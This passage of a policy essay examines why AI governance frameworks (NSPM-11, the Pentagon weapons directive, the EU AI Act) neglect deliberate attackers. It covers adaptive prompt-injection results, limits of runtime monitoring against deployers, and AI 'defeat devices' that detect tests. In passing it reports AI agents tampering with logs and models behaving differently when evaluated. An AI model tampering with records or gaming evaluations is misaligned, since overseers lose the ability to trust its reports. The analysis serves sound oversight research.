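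NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defence official's view that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. That is a sound rule for deciding who answers for a strike, but it would be fairer to operators if someone also had to tell them how the software behaves under attack.

Observers disagree about the memorandum as a whole. Klare sees it as part of a move towards caution, citing its requirements for testing and its limits on surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. On attacks, Klare's reading is more persuasive, at least when the memorandum is compared with the January strategy.

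### What the definitions leave out

| Term in NSPM-11 | Meaning | Mentions attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | No |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | No |
| Controllability | People can monitor a system and correct it | No |
| AI security | Protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability | Not explicitly |
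| AI incident response | Preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data | Yes |

The definition of robustness is close to NIST's but also covers conditions outside those intended. This helps, because an enemy will often try to push a system into unfamiliar conditions. But many attacks, like the fraudster's altered cheque in the bank example, work under ordinary conditions, so a system could meet this definition in most tests and still be easy to fool.

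The definition of incident response covers "intentional or unintentional" degradation and gives technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. Treating the two together is sensible because the people who first notice a fault often don't know whether someone caused it deliberately. Unfortunately, the term appears only in the list of definitions, and no provision in the public text assigns anyone to respond to AI incidents. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which might do so.

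Other orders could make up for some of these omissions. By 3 October, defence and intelligence leaders had to write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI and submit standard methods for testing AI systems. They also had to partner with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft and from "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copy on another model's answers. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems was due a month earlier. The public may see little of this work even if agencies finish it on time, because some is classified and officials have to review other parts before publication.

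### The rule against disabling a system

The assurance pillar contains the memorandum's firmest rule on deliberate interference. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, and that no one can materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Klare sees the memorandum's measures on contractors as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

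Unlike most AI governance documents, this rule requires a result. The government can achieve that result with suppliers by writing it into the contract, hosting the model itself and keeping a copy of the approved version. But contracts do not bind enemies, and nobody can guarantee that a language model will withstand every prompt injection. Nearly all protection against adversaries therefore has to come from "other means", and the memorandum leaves the details to later guidance.

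Enforcement is also stronger against suppliers than against agencies. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum sets no comparable penalty for an agency that deploys an easily deceived system.

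The rule could also slow down repairs. A supplier that discovers a new jailbreak or a poisoned component may need to change the model within hours, but a material change requires approval. Requiring approval is still reasonable, since an update is also a good way to introduce a backdoor, but agencies will need a fast procedure for emergencies.

### The missing weapons directive

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. An annual review could be useful against attackers, because countermeasures change quickly, but it also gives officials a yearly chance to relax the rules.

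The revision was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions. News coverage up to early December does not report a revised directive, and the department has not confirmed whether one exists. The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force, along with the requirement to test weapons "against adaptive adversaries" that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described in March.

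A late revision may be better than a rushed one. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate systems the department had deployed in haste. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new directive shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing rules to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), so outsiders have little information for assessing the danger.

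An earlier NDAA requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Section 1061 of the latest act requires it to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason. Waivers matter for resistance to attack because they can let an urgently needed weapon skip the senior review that checks whether testers considered an enemy's possible actions.

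In 2026, both houses began drafting provisions for the following year's NDAA that would go further. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's draft covers testing against adaptive adversaries and a repository of incidents. If the testing requirement became statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it and a revised directive could not drop it. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could give someone in the department the job that NSPM-11 defined but did not assign.

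## Institutional reasons for the gap

The Pentagon's weapons directive and the safety policies of frontier AI companies both name adversaries, even though the Pentagon and the companies had secrets to keep and no reliable way to measure resistance to attack. Any explanation for why other frameworks lack material on attackers must also account for these documents.

Six factors might explain the gap: the documents' purpose and authorship, the legal tradition behind them, the division of work between AI bodies and security bodies, the difficulty of measuring resistance to attack, secrecy, and financial incentives. The explanation based on purpose fits the documents best. Several of the others explain why requirements are weak, but not why some texts omit attackers entirely. Most of the evidence is indirect, because drafters rarely record why they left something out.

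### Principles meant to win trust

Organisations that publish ethical principles usually want people to trust how they will use AI. The public tends to ask who is in charge, whether decisions are fair and who is responsible when something goes wrong, so they focus on those questions. They may regard deliberate manipulation as a problem for engineers.

In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board gave four reasons why the Pentagon needed AI principles: the stakes were high, democratic and authoritarian countries were competing to set norms, the department needed trust inside and outside its ranks, and it wanted to rebuild its links with universities and companies. In explaining these reasons, the board cited threats from rival powers only as a reason for the United States to keep its technological lead, and did not mention that those rivals might tamper with American systems.

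The consultation had a similar emphasis. The board looked for experts in ten fields, none of them cybersecurity: computer science, AI, design, ethics, law, sociology, robotics, political science, arms control and military operations. It named 70 people who attended its expert sessions or gave interviews. Only one, a director at Bosch who worked on "Intelligent + Secure" connected devices, had a job title that referred to securing technology.

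However, these people knew more than their job titles suggest. Edward Felten and Lorrie Cranor, who both took part, were well known for their research on computer security. Miles Brundage, who gave an interview, was the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report about attackers. Heather Roff, who wrote the board's document with some of its members, was a co-author of that report. The board also discussed adversarial attacks in its supporting text, so it didn't leave them out of the five principles out of ignorance.

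A document's purpose therefore explains the gap better than its authorship does. The board interviewed the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising the weapons directive, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The revised directive covers enemy action in detail, and it came from a policy office rather than an engineering one. One person's career proves little, but it suggests that the same circle of experts could produce either kind of document.

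The EU's expert group also wanted to win trust, yet its guidelines for "trustworthy" AI, published the same year, gave data poisoning and hacking as examples of what a system should resist. Trust is arguably a good reason to discuss attacks, since soldiers have little reason to trust software that an enemy can fool. The board's stated aims explain what it emphasised, but it could still have added a sentence on attackers while pursuing them.

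### What a manufacturer can control

European product law makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of what they sell, an approach that works best for things they control, such as design, materials and instructions. Nolte and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the AI Act's duty on errors appears stricter than its duty on attacks. Providers can mostly control errors, which justifies a higher duty of care, whereas attacks by outsiders are harder to control and may justify a "(slightly) lower standard".

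AI governance frameworks do not require complete protection against manipulation, because nobody can anticipate every kind of attack and attackers keep adapting to the defences against known ones. Without some limit on responsibility, a small company selling recruitment software might have to answer for an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

The safety tradition also affects how people think about risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) interprets the Act through the safety-regulation principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To apply that test, the company needs some idea of how likely the harm is. Past failures can provide this for accidents but not for attacks.

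The Defense Innovation Board also drew on a safety tradition. Its example of good engineering was the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had operated for more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record doesn't show how well the reactors would withstand sabotage.

Providers don't control every cause of error, and they do control many of the defences against attack, which weakens the argument about control. One of Nolte and colleagues' examples of natural change is a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine and gets images that look different. The software provider doesn't control that purchase, yet the stricter duty still applies. Providers can't decide whether anyone will attack, but they do decide who can edit the training data, whether the model reads text from strangers, and what the model can do without approval.

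Some evidence suggests that control over the defences is what matters. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) describes a survey of fraud against cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

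These banks controlled the machines but not the thieves, and American banks had to pay when the machines failed. The comparison covers only four countries, which also differed in other ways, but it counts against the idea that a company should have a weaker duty merely because someone else carries out the attack.

The history of EU law is also a problem for the idea that the product-safety tradition caused the gap. If it had, the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act should have treated errors and attacks differently. The draft set the same standard for both, and the difference appeared later, in negotiations. The Cyber Resilience Act also sets conditions for selling products in the EU, yet it deals mainly with attackers.

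Nolte and colleagues point to another inconsistency in the AI Act. Recital 27 still defines technical robustness to include resilience to attempts to alter a system's use or performance, and they think this passage was carried over from the expert group's guidelines. The final wording may therefore result more from successive rounds of drafting than from any single theory of what manufacturers control.

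### Security rules in other documents

People who write AI policy often work in organisations that already have cybersecurity rules. They may refer readers to those rules and concentrate on what seems new about AI, such as bias or human oversight.

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 weapons directive refers designers to the department's general instruction on cybersecurity and to a military standard on system safety. NIST's framework also refers readers to separate security guidance. The Pentagon presented its ethical principles as an addition to existing law and policy.

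Europe has a similar division. Teichmann discusses two cybersecurity laws that apply alongside the AI Act: NIS2, which covers essential sectors such as energy, and DORA, which covers finance. He argues that cyber threats multiply the other risks of AI, and that regulators therefore need to coordinate the laws.

NIS2 and the EU's data protection law make up for some of what the AI Act omits. Nolte and colleagues note that both require organisational as well as technical security measures, unlike the AI Act's paragraph on attacks. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also take both kinds of measure to follow the provider's instructions. An employer with a recruitment tool may therefore have a legal duty to control staff access, even though Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention it.

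This division of labour largely works for ordinary hacking, where a reader who follows these references will find what the frameworks leave out. It worked much less well for attacks on AI models when the main frameworks appeared. The Joint Research Centre found in 2024 that the established security standards, the ISO/IEC 27000 family, were mostly relevant to the computing infrastructure underneath an AI system. Data poisoning, evasion and similar attacks needed separate coverage, and most of the work under way was only guidance.

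A doctored CV could still fool a company with a respected security certificate, because the applicant doesn't break into anything. A conventional security review could find nothing wrong, while an AI review might leave the matter to the security team.

Division of labour explains why authors might have believed that someone else was dealing with attacks, and it explains their silence better than most alternatives. But it cannot explain the weapons directive, which cites the cybersecurity instruction and still discusses enemies. A sentence about adversaries in the ethical principles would not have duplicated anyone's work.

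### Why resistance to attack is hard to certify

An auditor can easily check whether a company appointed a responsible manager, kept logs and ran a test, but no accepted test can certify that a system will withstand someone who studies its defences and adapts. Framework writers who want auditable requirements may therefore prefer to regulate processes rather than results.

The technical evidence for this difficulty is strong. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that defences with near-perfect scores could fail against tailored attacks. The same year, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against hidden instructions, and adaptive attacks got past all eight with success rates above 50%.

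*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured how misleading a fixed test can be. The researchers tested seven defences on two small language models, first with standard attacks not tailored to the defence and then, on the same sets of tasks, with attacks that changed in response to the results.

Once the attacks adapted, the highest success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. A regulator therefore can't correct a fixed test by adding a standard safety margin, because the right margin depends on the model. Larger models might give different figures.

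*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector that does 10% better on a standard benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The paper promotes combining several independent detection methods, and its case is stronger if single detectors are weak, but its claim is consistent with the other results.

Anderson used a thought experiment to explain why even a great deal of testing may not help. A large program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs finds about one a year. A defender has 10 million hours.

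Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, but Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs a year and have a 10% chance of finding Paddy's bug. His assumptions actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his point.

Anderson also described ways out of this trap, such as making the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find its bugs. That may help explain why only a filter in ordinary code withstood attempts to extract secrets in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. In the same study, three commercial models with their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked every secret. The first two did so within ten rounds.

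The filter stopped all 15,000 attacks in the test. If future attacks were a random sample of the same kind, a tester could be 95% confident that the true rate of successful attacks was below about 0.02%, or three divided by 15,000. They will not be a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. The filter also had a fairly simple job, since a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a bad hiring decision.

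A test result means more when researchers state what the attacker could do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, lets the attacker change a pop-up and the appearance of web pages the attacker controls, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence. The researchers refined the attacks separately for each defence, so their results apply to a specific and fairly determined attacker.

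They also found that earlier adaptive tests of such defences were limited. Of three defences they reviewed, one had been tested against adaptive attacks only in text, another against one fixed instruction aimed at it, and the third had not been tested against any attacks tailored to it. As of November 2026, then, even specialists had not agreed on a common way to test this kind of defence.

The difficulty of measuring resistance to attack explains why documents so often require security tests without specifying a passing score. It also fits the softer testing standard that Scharre noticed in the 2023 weapons directive. But there is no record that drafters weakened requirements for this reason, and other properties are also hard to measure.

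The Joint Research Centre doubted that standards could specify how to measure robustness to errors, or what accuracy to require, for every AI system. Nolte and colleagues add that a model can look more robust under one measure of accuracy than another. The EU still adopted a demanding requirement for robustness to errors. For security, the Centre suggested setting specific objectives for the whole system and verifying them by testing, which a regulator could do without a universal score.

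The measurement problem can't explain why some documents omit attackers. A ministry can write that an enemy may try to deceive its software even if it has no test for deception.

### What secrecy can explain

Military planners and companies have reasons to keep details of attacks secret. A published list of weaknesses would help attackers, and a precise statement of which attackers a system can stop would also reveal which ones it can't.

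Anderson described an intelligence agency's motive for keeping security flaws secret. If the head of an American agency learns of a new flaw in Windows, reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency's superiors would see its successes, but would probably never learn of foreign spies who used the same flaw against Americans. Such an agency has little reason to want public rules that force everyone to find and fix these flaws.

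If secrecy caused the gap, public documents would describe adversaries in general terms and leave the details to restricted versions, as some do. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the June memorandum on national security both provide for classified annexes, and Anthropic gives some employees fuller risk reports than it publishes.

But a general description of an adversary reveals almost no sensitive information. The Department of Defense has referred publicly to "adaptive adversaries" since 2012, and the current public directive names jamming, spoofing and decoys. NIST publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI. Engineers have debated the dangers of relying on an attacker's ignorance since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published two papers on the subject.

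Secrecy is a particularly poor explanation for the gap in the ethical principles, because the Defense Innovation Board published its discussion of attacks alongside them. It better explains why test results and performance levels are missing. Outsiders can't fully test this explanation, because a short public document looks the same whether or not a detailed, unpublished annex exists.

### Who pays for weak security

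Anderson's central argument was that security fails when the people who could protect a system don't suffer the losses from an attack. In an example he credited to the economist Hal Varian, computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon.

The recruitment tool shows how this could work with AI. In a hypothetical case, a provider sells the tool to 200 employers, and each loses €2,000 a year interviewing people who cheated by hiding text in their CVs, a total of €400,000. A defence that prevented all these losses would cost the provider €150,000 a year.

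The provider expects to lose only €20,000 a year from employers who notice and cancel, so it does nothing. If employers could recover half of their losses from the provider, it would face claims of €200,000 and the defence would pay for itself. Even then, the calculation leaves out honest applicants who missed an interview.

Buyers could solve the problem themselves if they could recognise a secure product. Anderson explains why they often can't by comparing security products to used cars. If half the cars on sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which, a buyer will pay about $2,000 at most, so the owners of good cars have no reason to sell. Likewise, a provider that spends more on security may be unable to charge for it, because customers can't tell its product from a cheaper one.

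Pressure to move quickly also contributes to the gap. Anderson argued that releasing a product quickly and fixing its security later is rational in markets where early success attracts more users and developers. Governments can have similar priorities. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon issued an instruction that "speed wins."

Companies have a stronger incentive to make a product work under normal conditions than to make it resist manipulation, because customers notice ordinary failures. Nolte and colleagues quote the European Commission's assessment of its 2021 AI Act proposal, which accepted that a business "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works". The Commission still wanted legal requirements on accuracy and robustness, to make substandard companies improve.

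By that reasoning, the law should be stricter on attacks than on errors, because the market does less to prevent attacks. The AI Act appears to do the opposite. Economic incentives may explain why companies neglect security, but not why legislators didn't correct those incentives.

Legislators may have found documentation easier to agree on. AI documents often involve large groups, which tend to accept general wording. About 25 defence organisations belonged to the working group that assisted the Defense Innovation Board, and more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians questioned its draft. The board wrote that their comments helped it avoid "compromising mission effectiveness". The Joint Research Centre reports that European standards committees had great trouble agreeing even on the scope of new work.

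This part of the argument is mostly inference, since neither organisation says that participants agreed on accountability and rejected stronger rules on attacks. Documentation can also take significant resources, and the Joint Research Centre warned that too many requirements, especially vague ones, would be highly counterproductive. But strong security can take many more resources, as OpenAI's new monitoring and adversarial training show.

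Later work has mostly extended Anderson's argument. In a survey of the field, Anderson and Moore discussed misaligned incentives and losses that fall on others. They identified measurement as a further challenge, since managing risks better requires measuring them better. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson reported that the subject had begun to influence policy on cybercrime and infrastructure. Governments therefore had access to the economic case for security rules well before they wrote their AI principles.

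### How the explanations compare

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how well it fits the two kinds of document that name adversaries.

| Explanation | Prediction | Weapons directive | Company policies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship and purpose | Texts meant to win trust omit attackers; texts meant to prevent a specific harm include those who might cause it | Fits on purpose, not on authorship | Fits on purpose | Aims documented; effect on wording inferred |
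| Legal tradition | Weaker duties on attack wherever product-safety law was the model | Outside EU product law | Outside EU product law | Suggested by Nolte and colleagues; no drafting record |
| Division of labour | Brief references to security rules that fill the gap | Fits only partly: has the references but also names enemies | Poor fit: misuse and theft are in the same policy | References documented; effect on wording inferred |
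| Measurement | Required tests, but no fixed level of resistance | Fits | Mostly fits | Difficulty documented; effect on drafters inferred |
| Secrecy | General descriptions in public, details elsewhere | Fits, but can't explain silence in other texts | Fits, with the same limit | Restricted versions documented; motive inferred |
| Incentives | Strong protection where the author bears the loss, weak protection elsewhere | Fits: the armed forces suffer if a weapon fails | Fits for theft, less well for misuse | Cash machine evidence; application to AI documents inferred |

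The weapons directive's purpose best explains why it covers enemies. The department wrote it to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack the wrong target. Enemies can cause such failures, so the directive could not do its job without addressing them. The ethical principles had a broader purpose, so they could leave enemies out without being obviously incomplete.

Purpose also explains the unusual scope of company safety policies. Companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes, so they considered terrorists, thieves and models that might act against their developers, but not dishonest job applicants.

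Financial incentives only partly predict which risks an AI company guards against. A company has good reason to protect its model weights from thieves because they are valuable property. But when Anthropic loosened its security standard in 2025, it gave preventing misuse such as biological attacks priority over stopping some thieves. A company that cared only about its own losses might neglect the risk of such an attack, since most of the victims would be strangers.

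Institutions may emphasize accountability out of self-interest, because they fear lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. This explanation is plausible, but it becomes less useful if almost any behaviour can count as evidence for it.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles didn't mention attackers, whereas the law Congress passed in December 2025 required a policy against seven named threats. A difference in purpose can explain this change, because the 2020 document was meant to set ethical principles and Congress wanted a security policy. The other three explanations can't easily account for it, because secrecy still mattered, researchers still had no accepted test for adaptive attacks, and the department still had separate cybersecurity rules.

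A simpler explanation is growing awareness, which probably played some part in the change. Jailbreaks and prompt injection became widely known only after chatbots spread in late 2022, so Congress, unlike the Defense Innovation Board, had familiar examples to draw on when it wrote the law. Awareness can't be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon had been writing about adaptive adversaries since 2012, and the board had warned of data poisoning in 2019.

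## Whether accountability works against someone acting in bad faith

The emphasis on accountability would matter less if accountability also protected people from deliberate attack. To some extent it does, because it gives honest companies reasons to defend their systems and helps investigators after an attack. It works poorly against attackers the law can't reach, and against companies that deceive their regulators, unless an independent party tests the system under ordinary conditions.

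### The case for accountability

No useful AI system can resist every attack, so whoever decides to use one should be accountable for the remaining risk. At the invented bank, an executive who has signed to accept responsibility for the risk of forged cheques has a reason to ask how much one successful fraud would cost, and to cap the amount the classifier can approve by itself. The cap would limit the damage even from an attack nobody had foreseen.

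Logs help detect attacks and trace them to an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on AI models in use, found that all four large providers surveyed identify their account holders and can trace requests. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. An investigator could use such logs to connect a series of failed jailbreaks with the one that worked, then look for other accounts using the same method. Tracing is harder if the attacker used a stolen account or if the customer had chosen OpenAI's option of keeping no data.

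Incident reports let other companies learn from one company's logs and block a method before anyone tries it on them. Liability gives companies a financial reason to do all this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with illustrative figures based on Indian data protection law. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and another 1 billion in reputational damage. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and that the authorities detect and punish it, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, more than five times the cost of complying. Complying would still be cheaper if the chance were only 3%.

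The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine, which is already large. By the same arithmetic, if a company hid its failures well enough to cut the chance of detection from 15% to 2%, its expected loss would fall to 70 million rupees, and breaking the rules would be cheaper than following them.

### Distant attackers, false records and paper compliance

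A court can't fine a foreign intelligence service, and a criminal in an uncooperative country has little to fear from an audit. Accountability can still make the company under attack spend more on defence. That helps against criminals who will move on to an easier target, but may not be enough against a state that wants one particular model.

Attackers and companies can also falsify the records that accountability relies on. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that most AI governance proposals implicitly assume good faith: companies disclose risks honestly, auditors are independent, and developers report changes to their models. Saparning writes that companies often choose their own auditors and set the audit's scope too narrowly for it to find serious defects.

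Saparning proposes a licence for each use of an AI system, based on scores for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every piece of evidence would have a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since it was stored, but not that the record was true, so the dishonest analyst's 300 false labels would have had valid hashes. None of the five scores directly measures resistance to attack. The scoring rule also contains a mistake, because Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but approves a system only if every score reaches a minimum. Taken literally, the rule could reject a system because its risk was too low, although Saparning presumably meant a higher score to indicate less risk.

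A company can also defeat the purpose of a rule without forging anything. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes a way to govern groups of AI agents in finance, concedes that an institution "can adopt the artifacts without the substance". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) explains that when duties increase with a system's assessed risk, companies have reasons to reduce their formal exposure without reducing the harm, for instance by moving a function to another country or passing the risk on to customers. Neither paper measures how often this happens, so they are better evidence that the incentive exists than of how many companies act on it.

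Outside audits only partly solve the problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor can see and how much the auditor must rely on what the company says. They judge that the best current practice is at the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. An audit of a frontier company today therefore depends partly on the company's honesty.

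### Twenty controls and twelve kinds of adversary

Ansari's study, published in September 2026, shows how much technical controls depend on the same honesty. It covers 20 mechanisms that operate while a model answers requests. Six monitor use, for example by counting the computation behind each request. Seven verify records or claims, for example by signing an AI agent's calls to outside tools. The other seven enforce limits, for example by filtering a model's output or suspending an account.

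Ansari first rated how ready each mechanism was, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using published research and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. The next step was to rate each one against 12 kinds of adversary, who had low, medium or high resources and one of four positions in the supply chain:

- the *developer*, who trains the model;
- the *deployer*, who runs it as a service;
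- the *user*, who sends it requests;
- the *fine-tuner*, who retrains it to change its behaviour.

Each mechanism could be adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each adversary, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms have a commercial version in use. But only 38 of the 240 adversary ratings are "adequate", and 22 of those concern users. The table shows how many mechanisms are rated adequate against users and deployers.

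| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

Deployers are harder to control because most of the mechanisms run on their systems. A deployer can turn off its filters, and if it hosts the model, it can also decide what usage data to hand over. Ansari points out that most writing on the subject still assumes deployers follow documented procedures, report honestly and accept oversight. The readiness ratings hold only under that assumption, and only for users with low or medium resources.

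Against a deployer with a state's resources, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three are partial: rate limits, signed tool calls, and secure hardware that can prove which model it ran. That adversary is an extreme case, since few regulators could control a foreign state running its own models. The medium row matters more for ordinary regulation, and it is not much better. Two mechanisms are adequate there. One is the secure hardware, which none of the four providers yet offers through its ordinary model service. The other is signed tool calls, which Anthropic and Google already use. Their signatures let the provider confirm that its records are intact, but don't yet let an outsider verify them independently.

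Reports of capability tests are rated adequate against fine-tuners, whatever their resources, because a retrained model should produce different results. Ansari marks these ratings for reconsideration because a capable adversary could skip the test, submit a different model or publish only the favourable results.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the study did not test any of the mechanisms by attacking them. A second person rechecked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the adversary ratings. Some of the adversary ratings may be too harsh on enforcement. A fine-tuner can train a model to avoid setting off its own safeguards, but a separate filter on the provider's computers may still work, and Ansari, who scored cautiously, gave no credit for that. Changing a few ratings would not alter the broad result, because the mechanisms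 depend on the deployer as a result of where they run.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen is a well-documented case of a regulated company defeating a test. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software, known as a defeat device, that detected official emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only while they ran. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 American vehicles had the software and that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) gives a worldwide total of 11 million vehicles.

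The laboratory results were accurate, since the cars did meet the limit during the test. Routine checks on cars already in use had not revealed the problem either. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, an independent research body. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011. The Commission began developing a road test, but had not introduced it when the scandal broke four years later.

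Accountability did eventually work against Volkswagen. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies in the United States and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that a German court convicted four former executives in May 2025, almost ten years after the scandal became public. But the fines and trials came after the cars had been on the road for years, and only because someone had taken measurements that the company couldn't control.

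American regulators responded by making their tests less predictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) warned manufacturers to expect extra tests under conditions drivers would meet in normal use. It did not specify the conditions, so manufacturers could no longer prepare for a single known test.

The EU made broader changes:

- A new test measures emissions on public roads, using portable equipment.
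- Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to declare every strategy their cars use to adjust emissions controls. If inspectors later find an undeclared one, the manufacturer has broken the rules.
- Authorities can carry out surprise tests, and interested third parties can test cars themselves.
- Since September 2020, the Commission has been able to test cars and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, as the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* explains.

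Each country must also check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered the year before, and at least a fifth of these checks must cover emissions. A country with 2 million new registrations would need to make 50 checks, only ten of which would have to cover emissions.

The road test seems to have helped. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed it, emitting no more than 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Earlier cars built to the same general standard averaged about 450 on the road. But 168 is more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. The test also leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and the European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might design cars to perform well only within its limits.

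*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the idea of a defeat device to AI. A system has one if it can distinguish a test from real use, changes its behaviour without disclosing this, and scores better in the test as a result. In one example, from April 2025, Meta submitted one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version. Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", so the concealment was less clear than Volkswagen's.

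Ferrara wants AI regulators to compare models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use, and notes that neither the EU AI Act nor the NIST framework includes such audits. The comparison would be particularly useful for models that have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because their developers may not know there is anything to declare.

### Three remedies

Governments could write duties to resist attack into AI rules, tie those rules to separate security standards, or rely on liability and insurance. They can combine all three, but an explicit duty is the best place to start because it can specify which attackers a system should withstand.

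An AI law could specify the adversary and the amount of effort that a system must resist. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this duty would stay strict. Good governance can reduce risk but can't remove it, so regulators struggle to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures, and a duty to achieve a result becomes something closer to due diligence. But the paper still treats due diligence as stricter than ordinary reasonable care, and a law could define due diligence to include tests by people who adapt their attacks.

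Companies might also design their systems around whatever the law measured. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows mathematically that providers can game some worst-case measures by randomising. Suppose a rule requires at least 75% accuracy for both men and women. One model scores 95% for men and 65% for women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that switches between them at random would average 80% for each group and could pass. Resistance to attack is also a worst-case measure, so providers may be able to game it in a similar way. Regulators can make this harder by varying their tests, as the EPA did, and by examining each model separately.

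Specialists can revise a separate security standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Saparning would tie AI licences to existing American cybersecurity controls, among other rules, but recognises the main weakness of standards, that a certificate may show only that a company followed the right procedures. General security standards can miss attacks on the model itself, and Europe's specialised standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft.

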